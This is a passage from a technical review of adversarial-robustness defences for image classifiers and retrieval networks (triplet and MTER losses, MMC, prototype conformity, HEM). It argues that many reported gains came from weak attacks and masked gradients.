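| Both | 63.7% and 44.3% | 61.1% and 44.4% |

Training on gradient attacks gave almost no robustness to C&W. The same was true on the other two datasets, where AT2L's error was 93.1% on photographs of cats and dogs and 89.3% on MNIST.

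The triplet term lowered the error in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 19.4 points, but the error rates themselves are poor measures of robustness. The gradient attacks had a budget of 0.3, which is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even so, the network trained on gradient attacks classified 58.2% of the attacked images correctly, and its clean accuracy stayed near 92%. The best networks today reach about 74% at 8/255. AT2L more likely learned to resist the single step that FGSM takes than to resist attacks in general.

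The C&W results have a different problem, because Li and colleagues give no limit on the size of the perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attack with no such limit should fool any classifier every time, and needs improving if it does not. An error of 35.7% therefore means that the search failed on nearly two-thirds of the images. The weight it could give to misclassification relative to perturbation size was capped, and a higher cap might have let it succeed.

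### Gains on defences that hide gradients

Li and colleagues also added the triplet term to three existing defences. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The randomisation defence resizes each image randomly and pads it at a random position before classifying it. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce.

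All three defences make the attacker's gradient useless or misleading. Athalye and colleagues had already broken them, at least in part, by changing how the attacker computes the gradient. For thermometer encoding, they ran the network normally but calculated the gradient as if each hard threshold were a smooth ramp. For randomisation, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations. For Defense-GAN, they calculated the gradient as if the step that replaces the image left it unchanged.

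The last column of the table gives the error rate they achieved against each original defence, without the triplet term. Their networks and attack settings differed from those of Li and colleagues.

| Defence and test | Error without triplet | Error with triplet | Error under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10, iterative attack | 20.9% | 13.4% | 70% |
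| Randomisation, ImageNet, FGSM | 19.0% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST, C&W | 8.4% | 4.7% | 45% |

Thermometer encoding shows why such gains are weak evidence. Its accuracy appeared to be 80% under the attack its inventors designed for it, but an attack using the better gradient cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without any encoding. The weaker attack had missed adversarial examples for half of the images. When an attack misses that many, a new training loss can lower the measured error by 7.5 points just by changing which examples the attack finds. The triplet term may also have removed some adversarial examples, but to show this, Li and colleagues needed to run the stronger attacks on each defence with and without the term. They cite the paper by Athalye and colleagues and acknowledge that such defences had been broken, but they kept the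 original attacks.

Their own results suggest that the attacks may have been too weak. An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, but in the thermometer experiment PGD caused an error of only 49.5% on an undefended network, less than the 51.5% that FGSM caused. By comparison, seven steps of PGD reduced the undefended network of Mao and colleagues to zero accuracy. An attacker who can see the network should also do at least as well as one who cannot, but attacks made on a different network raised the error with the triplet term to 43.0%, compared with 13.4% for attacks made on the network itself. Part of that difference comes from the change of network, because the clean error was also higher, at 17.7% instead of 7.2%.

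The triplet term did not always help on the other two defences. With randomisation, when the attacker prepared for a fixed set of random patterns, the triplet term raised the error under the DeepFool attack on three of four networks, in one case from 30.6% to 41.6%. The Defense-GAN figure in the table comes from the network that improved most under the C&W attack. On the other three networks, the error changed by 0.3 points or less, and on one of them it rose.

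### MTER: an attack aimed at another image's embedding

*Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (MTER; Zhong and Deng, 2019) measures triplet distances on the embedding, as TLA does, but uses a different training attack. The attack ignores the class scores and perturbs an image to make its embedding match that of an image from another class. This suits the triplet loss better than TLA's attack on the cross-entropy, which brings the embedding closer to a negative only as a side effect.

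At the start of each epoch, the method randomly divides the classes into sources and targets. Each batch takes half its images from each group and pairs them up. For a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$, training then has two steps:

1. Find a perturbation within the budget that brings the source's unit-length embedding as close as possible to the target's:

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\|\hat z(x_s+\Delta)-\hat z(x_t)\|^2$$

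2. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the clean images plus a hinge on the result of the attack:

$$\big[m+\|\hat z(x_s+\Delta)-\hat z(x_s)\|^2-\|\hat z(x_s+\Delta)-\hat z(x_t)\|^2\big]_+$$

The attack starts from the clean image and changes every pixel value by 1 (on the scale from 0 to 255) at each step. The printed update rule adds the sign of the gradient, which would push the embeddings apart, but the stated aim requires subtracting it. The cross-entropy loss uses no attacked images, so they affect training only through the hinge.

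The margin $m$ controls how far an attack may turn the embedding before the hinge penalises it. If the source is at 0 degrees on the unit circle and the target is at 80, a margin of $m=0.2$ keeps the hinge at zero until the attack turns the source by more than about 35.5 degrees, almost halfway to the target. With $m=1.4$, the largest value Zhong and Deng used, the limit is about 7 degrees. They found that a larger margin made a small network (LeNet-5) more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images, but made no difference to a ResNet-18.

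### MTER on MNIST

Zhong and Deng tested classification only on MNIST, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.3. Their main attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. The targeted attack in the last column pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
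| Softmax, single-step adversarial training | 99.6% | 99.9% | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| Softmax with MTER | 99.5% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 28.6% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| ArcFace, single-step adversarial training | 99.5% | 99.5% | 30.5% | 71.3% |
| ArcFace with MTER | 99.6% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 95.3% |

Training with a margin loss on clean images gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. ArcFace alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 10.4% to 28.6%, but accuracy under BIM was only 1.7%.

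The gap between 3.1% and 98.7% exaggerates MTER's benefit because MTER trained on images from an iterative attack, while the baseline trained only on single-step FGSM images. Training on FGSM images often gives no protection against iterative attacks, and the baseline was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Mao and colleagues' multi-step adversarial training is a fairer comparison. It kept 93.87% accuracy at the same perturbation budget under a stronger attack.

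The attacks are also weak. BIM takes about 80 steps of size 1 to cover a budget of 76.5, so a pixel that moves the wrong way more than once or twice cannot reach the opposite edge. The 98.7% figure is also inconsistent with the other results for the same network. FGSM did more damage than BIM with a single step. So did the targeted attack, although it has to produce one particular wrong label and any wrong label counts as a success for BIM. Images made with BIM on other networks also did more damage than BIM with full access, reducing MTER's accuracy to between 97.3% and 97.5%. Athalye and colleagues list two of these patterns, one step beating many and transferred attacks beating direct ones, among the signs of masked gradients.

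Saturated probabilities, which can leave BIM with no gradient to follow, may contribute to this pattern. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears with ArcFace, where Zhong and Deng used a scale of only 10. The targeted attack alone shows that MTER's accuracy at this budget is at most 95.1%. That is far above the accuracy of an undefended network but close to what ordinary multi-step adversarial training achieves.

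Zhong and Deng name a method by Na and colleagues as one of the closest to MTER. It also trains on images attacked in a single step and pulls each attacked image's embedding towards that of the original. Athalye and colleagues report that this method kept about 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 0.015, while multi-step adversarial training kept over 70%, so pulling the embeddings together evidently does not make up for a weak training attack.

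### MTER on face recognition

The face-recognition experiments have a better baseline. Zhong and Deng fine-tuned ArcFace-trained ResNet-50 networks in two ways. One added MTER, and the other only added images from the same iterative attack on the embedding to the training data.

They then simulated impersonation by altering each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW to resemble one of five target people, changing each pixel value by up to 10. An attack counted as a hit if the embeddings of the altered photograph and the target were closer than the threshold for declaring a match. They set this threshold so that, without an attack, one in a thousand pairs of different people would be declared a match. A lower hit rate is better.

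| Training set | ArcFace | With attacked images | With MTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (10,575 people) | 100.0% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 (9,131 people) | 100.0% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS1M (85,164 people) | 100.0% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

On the two smaller training sets, MTER cut the hit rate by more than 20 points compared with training on the same kind of attacked images. On MS1M it made almost no difference at this budget, but fine-tuning the MS1M network on VGGFace2 lowered the hit rate to 19.5%. All the MTER networks had between 99.5% and 99.8% accuracy on LFW without an attack.

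These hit rates are lower bounds, because the attack took only about twelve steps and was the same one MTER had trained against. The pattern reversed when the budget was halved to 5. On MS1M, the hit rate was 7.9% with MTER and 20.1% with the baseline. The two methods were close on CASIA-WebFace (3.5% and 5.7%) and VGGFace2 (6.1% and 5.5%).

### Attacking an embedding without a classifier

Face recognition is a form of retrieval, in which a system embeds a query image and returns the closest stored images. The usual measure is recall at one (R@1), the share of queries whose nearest stored image belongs to the right class. Retrieval systems are trained to separate classes by distance, so they should resist attack if such training is enough to make a network robust.

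In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested networks trained with contrastive and triplet losses on photographs of birds, cars and products. The contrastive loss pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes apart pairs from different classes. R@1 was between 59% and 74% on clean images. Five steps of PGD with a budget of 0.01, less than a third of 8/255, reduced it to 4.0% or less on all three datasets.

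An attacker has several ways to do this without any class scores. The simplest is to push the query's embedding as far as possible from where it started, which requires no access to the stored images (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, 2025). *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also attacks the stored images, as a dishonest seller might do to promote a product. This attack minimises a triplet-like loss that is zero once the altered image is closer to the query than all the others. With a budget of 8/255, it moved product images from an average position halfway down the list to the top 0.1%.

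### Defending a retrieval network

Adversarial training is harder with a metric loss than with cross-entropy, because a metric loss compares each image with other images, whose embeddings also move during training, instead of with a fixed label. Panum and colleagues attack only the positive image in each pair or triplet, because changing the distances to negatives can make training unstable. The table gives R@1 for their contrastive loss with the same five-step attack.

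| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean and attacked | Adversarial training, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 59.1% and 3.9% | 58.2% and 20.3% |
| Cars (CARS196) | 74.0% and 1.4% | 72.1% and 35.7% |
| Products (SOP) | 71.8% and 0.7% | 66.7% and 53.6% |

The triplet loss did much worse on products, scoring 39.3% under attack. This may be partly because of its hinge, which gives the training attack no gradient when a triplet already satisfies the margin. All these figures may be too high, because the test attack was short and the networks were trained on a single-step attack.

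Zhou and colleagues found that direct adversarial training at 8/255 made their ranking networks collapse, just as training on the hardest negatives had in FaceNet. To avoid this, they attack the positive and the negative together, moving their embeddings towards each other, and then train the network to separate them. If the attack succeeds completely, the two embeddings coincide and the loss equals the margin. This is the same value as after a collapse, so collapsing would not reduce the loss.

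Their defence greatly reduced clean accuracy. On products, R@1 without an attack fell from 62.9% to 47.5%, while R@1 under the attack that pushes the query away from its original embedding rose from 0% to 21.2%. On birds, clean R@1 fell from 53.9% to 27.5%, and R@1 under attack reached only 11.1%.

Systems that group unlabelled images into clusters are more vulnerable, because an attacker may alter both images in a comparison. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, trains several networks on different parts of the data, using adversarial images made to fool all of them together. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, R@1 on birds was 7.2% without a defence, 18.0% with adversarial training and 24.0% with the ensemble. The networks decide by a vote, which Ke chose over averaging because an attacker could differentiate an average. Ke tested only PGD, so part of the ensemble's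 six-point advantage may come from the vote hiding gradients from the attack. Ke also reports that each network in the ensemble is more robust on its own than the other defences, which suggests that the advantage does not come only from the vote.

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) certifies robustness, so its guarantee does not depend on the strength of a test attack. It smooths a retrieval network to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, then calculates a Euclidean radius within which no perturbation can change R@1.

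More recent work starts from large pretrained networks and tries to preserve what they already do well. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, study networks that identify where a photograph was taken. Two current models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, kept at most 0.2% R@1 under a budget of only 1/255. The proposed fine-tuning combines three terms:

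- the model's original metric loss on clean images;
- a ranking loss that requires the attacked query to be closer to its farthest positive than to the nearest negatives;
- a penalty on the distance between the attacked query's embedding and the embedding that the original, frozen model gave the clean query.

Their attack increases the distance to the nearest positive minus the distance to the nearest negative, without a hinge, so it has a gradient even for the queries the model gets right most confidently. They count an attack as successful only when the first image in the full ranking is incorrect. They found no sign of gradient masking.

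Kira and colleagues limited the loss of clean R@1 on validation images to five points. Within that limit, their method raised R@1 under attack from zero to 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ. Plain adversarial training with a hinge ranking loss always exceeded the limit, and it became more robust than their method only when it lost about three times as much clean R@1. On the test sets, with perturbations of up to 2/255, their method matched the most robust version of plain adversarial training and kept about ten more points of clean R@1. At 4/255, plain adversarial training was 6 to 9 points more robust. The five-point limit applied only to validation images, and on test sets with large changes in conditions, their method lost up to 24 points of clean R@1.

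## Separating class features without adversarial training

The triplet methods all train on attacked images, but some researchers hoped that a loss which separates the classes well enough would make a network robust without adversarial training. Training would then take about as much computation as usual, and the network would keep the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training loses. Two defences from 2019 seemed to achieve this on CIFAR-10, with reported adversarial accuracies between 25% and 31%, where an ordinary network has almost none. By 2020, stronger attacks had reduced both defences' accuracy to below 1%.

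### Fixed class centres

The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replaces cross-entropy altogether. It gives each class $l$ a centre $\mu_l$ in embedding space before training and never moves it. The loss is half the squared distance from an image's embedding to the centre of its class:

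$$\ell_{\text{MMC}}=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2$$

The class centres all have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and are arranged so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the cosine between any two centres is $-1/9$ and the distance between them is about 14.9. The classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre.

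The older center loss has the same formula as MMC but updates the centres during training. Used alone, it has a trivial solution in which the network shrinks every embedding and centre to zero, so it needs cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. MMC needs no push term, negatives or mining because its centres are fixed and cannot shrink.

Two other losses model each class as a Gaussian cloud of embeddings but keep the softmax. The large-margin Gaussian mixture (L-GM) loss learns the mean and spread of each cloud and adds a margin. Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis (MMLDA) uses the same fixed centres as MMC and applies a softmax to the negative squared distances. Because the centres have equal length, most terms cancel:

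$$\ell_{\text{MMLDA}}=-\log\frac{e^{-\|z-\mu_y\|^2/2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|z-\mu_l\|^2/2}}=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_y}}{\sum_l e^{z\cdot\mu_l}}$$

This leaves ordinary cross-entropy with fixed weight vectors. An embedding can still lower this loss by moving outward past its centre, whereas the MMC loss is lowest at the centre.

### The sample-density argument

Pang and colleagues start from Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 theoretical result that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has a fixed number of images, but a training loss can pack their embeddings more tightly. Pang and colleagues hope that each embedding then has enough neighbours of its own class for the network to learn a reliable prediction there.

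They define the density at a point as the number of training embeddings in a small region around it, divided by the region's volume. For the region they take all points whose loss lies between $C$ and $C+\Delta C$. Under MMC this is a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the class centre, and the density for class $k$ is

$$\text{density}\;\propto\;\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in the class, $p_k$ is the distribution of their losses and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. As the loss falls, the shell shrinks and the density rises steeply. (The formula treats $\Delta C$ as the thickness of the shell. With the true thickness the exponent is $(d-2)/2$, which doesn't affect the argument.)

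A softmax loss gives no such control, because it depends only on differences between scores. With an ordinary linear layer, points with about the same loss lie between two parallel planes, in a region that extends without limit. If the classes form Gaussian clouds of unequal spread, the region can be a shell that grows as the loss falls, so better-fitted images can be more thinly scattered. The softmax also groups images by both their true class and their closest wrong class. On CIFAR-10, that leaves an average of 500 training images in each group, compared with 5,000 per class for MMC.

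The argument is weakest in the step from density to robustness. Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns the number of images, and moving embeddings closer together adds no information about what nearby images look like. Density also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we shorten the centres from length 10 to length 1 and scale down the network's output by the same factor, the density rises by a factor of $10^d$ and every prediction stays the same. Most importantly, the loss has no term for the embedding of a perturbed image.

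### Accuracy under the original attacks

An attack on cross-entropy might fail against a network trained without it, so Pang and colleagues designed their own attack objectives. Their untargeted attack maximises the distance between an image's embedding and the centre of its true class, and their targeted attack minimises the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-32 with a budget of 8/255 and fifty attack steps. For the last two rows, the network was trained on images from an untargeted ten-step attack.

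| Training loss | Clean | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | at most 1% |
| Cross-entropy with center loss | 92.8% | 4.3% | at most 1% |
| MMLDA | 92.4% | 9.7% | at most 1% |
| L-GM | 92.5% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| MMC with random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Cross-entropy, adversarial training | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% |
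| MMC, adversarial training | 81.8% | 55.0% | 70.1% |

The ranking fits the theory well. Tight clusters around random centres help, and spreading the centres evenly helps more. The deeper ResNet-110 reached 31.4% under the untargeted attack.

They also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. As they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as evidence of real robustness. However, SPSA used the same objective as PGD, so the agreement suggests that the gradients of that objective were accurate but does not show whether the objective was a good one.

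### Why those attacks missed

Moving an embedding away from its own class centre does not necessarily bring it closer to another. Suppose two classes have centres at −10 and 10 on a line, and an image of the second class has its embedding at 11. The gradient of the distance from 10 points outwards, so the untargeted attack pushes the embedding to 12, 13 and beyond, and the prediction never changes. With ten classes there is also an outward direction that leads away from all nine wrong centres.

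Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked MMC and twelve other recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first examined the class scores, which for MMC are negative distances to the centres, and found the largest close to 0 and the rest near −200. These values fit squared distances, since the squared distance between two centres is about 222. A softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero.

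Dividing all the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. The division changes no prediction, so the drop suggested that the original attack had overstated the model's robustness. The next attack removed the softmax and minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn. With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), it reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the MMC paper contains no adaptive attacks. That is unfair, because their own final objective is twice the targeted objective of Pang and colleagues. The outcomes most likely differed because Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class as a target. An attack that fails on 27% of the images with one target may well succeed on them with another.

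One of the original experiments had produced similar evidence. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, Pang and colleagues used a better objective, the squared distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the squared distance to the right one. The attack fooled the MMC network with perturbations of average length 0.17. Spread evenly over the image, such a perturbation changes each colour value by less than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, while the budget allows 8. An embedding that starts exactly at its centre has to move at least 7.45 units, half the distance between two centres. The network therefore stretches the perturbation about 44-fold, which cancels the benefit of the wide gap between classes.

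### The same networks under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included MMC in their AutoAttack evaluation, with and without adversarial training, along with the second defence of 2019, the prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues (described below). The table compares each defence's originally reported accuracy with its accuracy under AutoAttack, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | Reported under attack | AutoAttack |
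|---|---|---|---|
| MMC, ResNet-110 | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training, ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Prototype conformity, ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |

They also ran ordinary PGD on each network, with a hundred steps and five restarts, and varied the objective and the step size. One objective was cross-entropy. The other, from Carlini and Wagner, is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score, which is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. The table shows the remaining accuracy with a small step (a tenth of the budget) and a very large one (twice the budget).

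| Network | Cross-entropy, small and large step | Score difference, small and large step |
|---|---|---|
| MMC | 85.7% and 85.7% | 1.9% and 1.4% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 56.0% and 56.2% | 44.4% and 45.8% |
| Prototype conformity | 17.0% and 4.4% | 18.3% and 4.4% |

For MMC, the attack's success depended heavily on the objective and hardly at all on the step size. With the same search and number of steps, one objective left 85.7% accuracy and the other left under 2%. AutoAttack's search on cross-entropy left 89.48%, the worst failure of that component on any deterministic network tested. Square, which uses no gradients, left only 35.82%, a clear sign of masked gradients. These figures also show that the authors' own attack was considerably better than the standard one, but still not strong enough.

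### MMC combined with adversarial training

With adversarial training, MMC had 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is real robustness, but MMC probably contributed little to it. In the same evaluation, a ResNet-18 that Wong, Rice and Kolter had trained with an ordinary loss and a low-compute one-step attack had 43.21% accuracy and was more accurate on clean images (83.34%).

MMC may even have made the network less robust. Its accuracy dropped 11.5 points from the reported value, while ordinary adversarially trained networks typically dropped three to five. If Pang and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline had also dropped three to five points from its reported 53.9%, its accuracy would have been about 50%. This is only an estimate, because Croce and Hein did not test that baseline. But Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another technique were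 less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation is that the other technique can prevent the training attack from finding adversarial examples, so the network doesn't learn to resist them.

In the original results, for networks trained on targeted attacks, doubling the budget to 16/255 cut the baseline's accuracy under untargeted PGD from 47.8% to 16.0%, but MMC's only from 53.5% to 45.1%. Such a small drop also suggests that PGD more likely failed to find MMC's adversarial examples than that few exist.

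### Prototypes at several depths

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, keep cross-entropy and add a distance loss at several layers. Each class has a prototype $c_l$, which the network learns along with its weights. With $K$ classes, the prototype conformity loss for one image is

$$\ell_{\text{PC}}=\|z-c_y\|-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq y}\big(\|z-c_l\|+\|c_y-c_l\|\big)$$

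The first term pulls the embedding towards its class prototype. The sum pushes the embedding away from the other prototypes and the prototypes away from one another.

The loss has no hinge, so it keeps falling as the classes move apart. If every embedding sits on its prototype and all the prototypes are a distance $D$ apart, the loss is $-2D$, and the network can lower it without limit by scaling up the embeddings and prototypes. As with LMNN without its pull term, this scaling does not improve robustness. It also lengthens the embeddings, which can saturate the softmax.

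In a later journal version, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues square all the distances. This changes the loss more than it seems to. The squared length of $z$ appears once with a plus sign and, averaged over the other classes, once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_z\,\ell_{\text{PC}}=2\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq y}c_l-c_y\Big)$$

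which no longer depends on $z$. Every embedding of a class gets the same push in the same direction, wherever it lies, and nothing draws the outlying ones back to the prototype. The unsquared version does pull them in.

They also use deep supervision. In their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-110, the loss acts on the last embedding and on two earlier layers, one of them through a small side branch. A perturbation grows as it passes through the network, and they want to separate the classes before it has grown much. They train for 200 epochs with cross-entropy alone and 300 more with the joint loss. At test time the network predicts through its softmax.

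The stated justification for the method is a version of the nearest-neighbour condition, but training neither measures nor limits how far an allowed perturbation can move an embedding.

### Reported accuracy and the step size

The table gives Mustafa and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
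| Cross-entropy | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% |
| With prototype conformity | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| With prototype conformity and FGSM training | 91.28% | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| With prototype conformity and PGD training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

Deep supervision seemed to account for half the effect. Accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the loss on only the last embedding, 20.7% with one more layer and 27.2% with all three. Applying the loss to the network's first layer alone gave no robustness and lowered clean accuracy to 74.3%.

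The conference paper's PGD search was too short. It starts at a random point inside the budget and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Together the steps can move a colour value by at most the full budget, so a value that starts below its original level can never reach the upper edge. The journal version reports a step of a quarter of the budget but the same accuracies.

When Croce and Hein attacked their copy of the network with a hundred steps of the original size and five restarts, its accuracy was 17.0%, about half the reported figure. With steps twice the size of the budget, it was 4.4%. Steps that large move almost every colour value from one edge of the allowed range to the other, and Croce and Hein compare the result to an informed random search. They work better than small steps, which suggests that the loss surface is rugged and small steps get stuck on it. Changing the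 objective made little difference here. Targeting each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy to about 1%, and after the full ensemble of attacks the network still classified only 28 of the 10,000 test images correctly.

Their network matches none of the rows above in clean accuracy or reported accuracy under attack, and they do not say whether its training included attacked images. Their result therefore does not directly refute the 46.7% for PGD training, but that figure is doubtful. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, and here clean accuracy rose. In Croce and Hein's evaluation at 8/255, no deterministic CIFAR-10 network with more than 90% clean accuracy reached 37% under AutoAttack. Mustafa and colleagues also lack the control that would isolate the effect of their loss, which is the same ResNet-110 with PGD training and plain cross-entropy.

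### Checks that did not catch the problem

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking using the signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. Iterative attacks did more damage than FGSM. Attacks with full access to the network did more damage than images transferred from another network, which left accuracy at 76.4% without adversarial training and 88.8% with it. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew. The defence passed every check, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 0.28%. Such checks can expose a flawed evaluation, but passing them doesn't show that the evaluation is reliable.

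They also ran an adaptive attack that maximised the prototype loss together with the cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 27.2% to 27.1% without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.8% with it. This attack changed only the objective, although the problem was the short search.

Even Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, would have been reassuring about prototype conformity. It left 33.91% accuracy on the network Croce and Hein tested, within two points of the reported 32.32%, and was the weakest of the four attacks. For MMC, however, comparing Square with the attack on cross-entropy would have revealed the gradient masking.

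### Other distance losses in the same network

The journal version compares prototype conformity with three older losses, applied at the same depths in the same kind of network, without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Center | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive | 24.5% | 9.0% |
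| Triplet | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Prototype conformity | 27.2% | 25.9% |

Mustafa and colleagues' comparison can't support their conclusion that distance-based losses suit robust learning better than cross-entropy. Their best network classifies 27.2% of images correctly under attack, but a thorough attack on a network of the same design left almost none correct, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each loss obstructs a ten-step search. On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss also comes within two points of the best loss without using prototypes. Other networks trained with metric losses on clean images, Zhong and Deng's ArcFace classifier and Panum and colleagues' retrieval networks, kept almost no accuracy under iterative attacks.

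### Random noise compared with attack

MMC did improve robustness to random image changes, a weaker property than adversarial robustness. Pang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to test images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 52.0% for cross-entropy, 57.9% for MMLDA, 59.2% for L-GM and 69.3% for MMC, while adversarially trained networks reached 78.9% to 83.5%. Under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, however, MMC reached 87.2%, cross-entropy 83.5% and the adversarially trained networks only 73.7% to 76.0%.

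There is no reason to doubt these gains, since random noise doesn't use gradients and a defence can't inflate its accuracy by hiding them. But they provide very little evidence of robustness to attacks. Noise of that strength has a typical Euclidean length of about 2.8, and MMC still classified more than two-thirds of the images correctly. The longest perturbation allowed by the budget of 8/255 has length 1.74, and AutoAttack fooled an MMC network on every test image within that limit. A new loss tested only on Gaussian noise has not been tested for adversarial robustness, even if the noise is stronger than the usual attack budget.

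### High error margin loss

*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (2025) proposes the high error margin (HEM) loss, which acts on class scores instead of distances between embeddings. Its argument starts from two faults of cross-entropy, which the following scores for four classes illustrate. The true class is listed first, and the HEM margin is 0.5.

| Scores | Cross-entropy | HEM |
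|---|---|---|
| 1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.0, −0.7 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.0, −3.5 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

In the first row the answer is right by a wide margin, but cross-entropy is still well above zero and keeps driving the scores apart. Cross-entropy is lower in the last row, where the answer is wrong, than in the second row, where it is right, because the network has lowered the score of a class that was never close to having the highest score.

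HEM penalises a wrong class only if its score comes within the margin of the true class's score. In the last row, the second class scores 0.1 above the true class, so it violates the margin by 0.6, and the loss is $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$. An older multi-class margin loss averages penalties over all classes, including those with no violation. The average is then close to zero before the network has learned to classify every image, and training stalls, especially when there are many classes. The HEM values in the example match an average over the violating classes only.

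HEM stops pushing scores apart once they reach a margin, which puts less pressure on the network to inflate them until the softmax saturates. This should help with one cause of masked gradients. But it doesn't widen the input margin, because the network can reach a gap of 0.5 just by scaling up its scores, as with AT2L. HEM is also a poor objective for an attack, since it is zero, with no gradient, for every image that the network classifies correctly by more than the margin.

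*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* reports that HEM outperforms cross-entropy on adversarial robustness and four other tasks, such as rejecting images of unknown classes, across more than eighteen network architectures and eight datasets. Cross-entropy is a very low baseline for adversarial robustness unless training includes attacked images. MMC beat it by 21 points under the attacks in its own paper but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. HEM would count as a defence only if its advantage held under AutoAttack and over an adversarially trained network of the same size.

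## Normalised features and weights in adversarial training

Fixed class centres added little to adversarial training and may have weakened it. A milder option keeps cross-entropy and adversarial training but replaces the ordinary softmax with the normalised one used in face recognition. Pang and colleagues try this in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* and report gains of more than five points under PGD-20 for almost no extra computation. Most of that gain disappears under their own better attack, probably because their standard attack uses class scores on the wrong scale.

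### The altered losses

Hypersphere embedding (HE) normalises the embedding and the class weight vectors and drops the constants $b_l$, as NormFace does. The network's prediction, $\tilde f(x)$, is a softmax over the cosines, without NormFace's scale. The training loss, $\mathcal L^m$, is the CosFace loss with scale $s$ and margin $m$.

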